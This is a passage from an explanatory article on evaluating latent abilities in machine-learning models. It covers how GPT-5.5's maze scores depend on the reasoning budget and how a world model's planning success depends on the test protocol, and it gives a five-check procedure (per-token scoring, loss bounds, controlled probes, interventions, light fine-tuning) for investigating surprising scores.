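GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten larger mazes, and three of those four had no path to find. It ran out of tokens in only two of the six failures, though Rodríguez Salgado takes the result as evidence that the search needed more tokens than the budget allowed. In three of the other failures, the model gave the right path length but a path that didn't match the answer key. The key holds at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of these answers may have been valid.

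Trying out paths in text is a valid way to solve a maze, and the 96% score is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can solve mazes like these with that budget. But the method matters for predicting how a model will do under other conditions. A model that searches in text should lose most of its ability when it has to answer immediately, as GPT-5.5 did, while a model that could trace the path visually might not.

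### Readable positions and failed plans

*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a network that turns each video frame into a vector and predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. A planner uses the network to simulate many action sequences and chooses those that should end closest to the goal. In the paper's simplest test, TwoRoom, a dot has to move around two rooms connected by a door.

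Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt and retrained this network. A linear probe could read the dot's position from the vectors with a correlation of 0.9988, compared with about 0.996 in the original work. The original work also reported that the planner reached about 87% of its goals, but Singh found that this rate depended on the test. With the original released weights, the planner reached 84% of its goals when the goal was the dot's position 25 frames later in a recorded run and the planner had 50 steps, as in the released code. With the same weights, it reached 14% when goals were 100 frames ahead and it had 150 steps, as the original paper's appendix describes. It reached 8% when the goal was the target of the recorded run and it started from the same 50 points as in the first test.

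Singh also compared three trained networks. The prediction error in the table is divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves, so 1 means no better than that assumption.

| Network | Prediction error, one step | 25 frames ahead, 50 steps | 100 frames ahead, 50 steps | 100 frames ahead, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
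| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, networks with lower prediction error planned better. For distant goals, the network with the highest error was by far the best, and with 50 steps the other two finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did. The earlier version reached 80% of the distant goals, so most of them were reachable. Prediction accuracy may not be the cause, however, because the network with the highest error also saw only one past frame at a time, while the others saw three. Each figure comes from 50 attempts and one training run, so the difference between 84% and 94% could be chance.

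In the corrected version, a linear probe explained 99.7% of the variation in position both when the planner reached 94% of its goals and when it reached 20%. Besides the dot's position, planning requires predictions that remain useful over many steps and a search that uses them well, and a position probe tests neither of these.

### Five checks on a score

These cases suggest an order for investigating a surprising score, from the cheapest check to the most expensive.

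| Check | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score each position separately | Almost nothing, since evaluation already computes every term | Right tokens produced by a shortcut |
| Estimate the best achievable loss | A stronger model, or knowledge of how the data arise | Error that no available model avoids |
| Probe with controls | Labels and access to hidden states | Information in a form the probe can't read |
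| Intervene on hidden states | Matched inputs, and many runs | Second copies, and information spread over many positions |
| Fine-tune lightly | Training runs, including one on a comparison network | Abilities that need more training to appear |

Scoring each token or digit separately would immediately expose the path-star model's one bad token and the multiplication model's four bad digits. Scoring answers both under teacher forcing and when the model generates them itself also helps, because the two scores can differ widely. Evaluators should also check that the loss is correct. In several training runs, Singh saw the validation loss jump around without improving. The cause was a layer that rescales activations using averages stored during training. In one network these averages were out of date, and the measured loss was 4.60 instead of about 0.015 on the same data.

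The lowest achievable expected loss is the entropy of the targets given their contexts, so any model's expected loss is an upper bound on that entropy. If one model has a loss of 2.0 nats and another has 1.4 on the same targets and contexts, at least 0.6 nats of the first model's loss is avoidable. If no other model does better, the loss may already be the lowest possible, or all the available models may share the same weakness.

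The lowest loss a network can reach also depends on its input. Singh's first version had to predict movement over five frames from only one of the five actions, and its loss stalled at about 0.31. With all five actions and corrected preprocessing, the loss fell to 0.0086. Position could be read equally well from both versions, so the stalled loss did not indicate a poor representation.

Random labels, untrained networks and held-out structures guard against probes that compute the answer themselves. Singh's experience suggests also checking that the probe and the task use the same kind of input. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom. The planner did worse than random actions, while a probe on the real frames explained 99% of the variation in position. The copy looked almost the same to a person, but its vectors were 25 times farther from the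 nearest real ones than real ones were from each other. Measuring that distance took little effort and would have revealed the problem before any planning test.

An intervention takes more work than a probe, but it tests whether the network uses the information. Even a clear result may hold for only one trained network. Singh planned a test in advance to find out whether the planner does better when the goal is in the same room. With 110 pairs of goals at matched distances, the advantage was 39.1 percentage points. It fell to 12.7 after a correction to the scale of the actions, and in the corrected network it was −6.4, which is consistent with no difference. This was a test of behaviour, but a circuit or direction that researchers find in a single network may also be specific to that network.

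Light fine-tuning tests whether a small amount of training brings out an ability. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a model only on the individual edges of a path-star graph, then fine-tuned it only to name the first node of a path. The model was highly accurate on paths left out of the fine-tuning. Those paths share only the centre with the others, so the fine-tuning examples contained no information about which nodes belong to them. The model must have learned that from the edges, although fine-tuning taught it how to use the information.

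Most tasks don't separate old and new information so neatly, and the training may teach the ability itself, as Garcia's retraining on counting may have done. If a comparison network without the supposed ability needs far more examples to reach the same accuracy, the original probably had a useful part of the solution. In a related comparison, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on path-finding with frozen embeddings, which prevented nodes on the same path from moving together, and those networks failed to learn the task.

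The auxiliary target for multiplication was used in training from the start and specified the intermediate result at every answer position. Because it taught the network the computation, it doesn't count as light fine-tuning.

### Behaviour and internal evidence

There is a good case for judging models only by their outputs, since outputs are what affect people and hidden states are easy to misinterpret. Someone who needs a model for one fixed job, with a fixed prompt, can test it on that job and ignore the rest.

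A model's behaviour depends on the conditions, and any evaluation covers only some of them. Enough correct answers to new problems show that a model can solve such problems under the test's conditions, but a model that fails the test might still succeed under others. One of Ding and Zhang's models succeeded when the question format changed, and GPT-5.5 solved 96 mazes instead of 15 when it had a larger reasoning budget.

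These tests and the one with a random first node, which revealed the shortcut in path-star graphs, were all behavioural. Testing with a wider range of prompts, formats and altered inputs can therefore answer many questions about hidden abilities without looking inside the network. Rodríguez Salgado recommends that evaluations also record a model's strategy, its efficiency and how it fails.

Evidence from inside a network is most useful when every attempt to get the right answer from it has failed. A small repair may be enough if the answer is readable somewhere inside the network and the network causally uses it, but changing the output layer won't help if the running sum is missing after the last attention step. This distinction matters especially to anyone who publishes a model's parameters, because users can then retrain the model in ways the original evaluation didn't cover.

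A workable compromise is to credit a model with an ability only if a stated procedure gets it to do the task on new problems, and to report the procedure along with the score. The procedure might be a different prompt, a shifted threshold or fine-tuning on 500 examples. If a probe can read the information but no procedure can turn it into answers, that would be a reason for more tests but would not yet count as an ability. People can still dispute how much retraining is acceptable before the credit belongs to the training, but they can use the comparison network to measure how much the same training achieves without the original model's head start.
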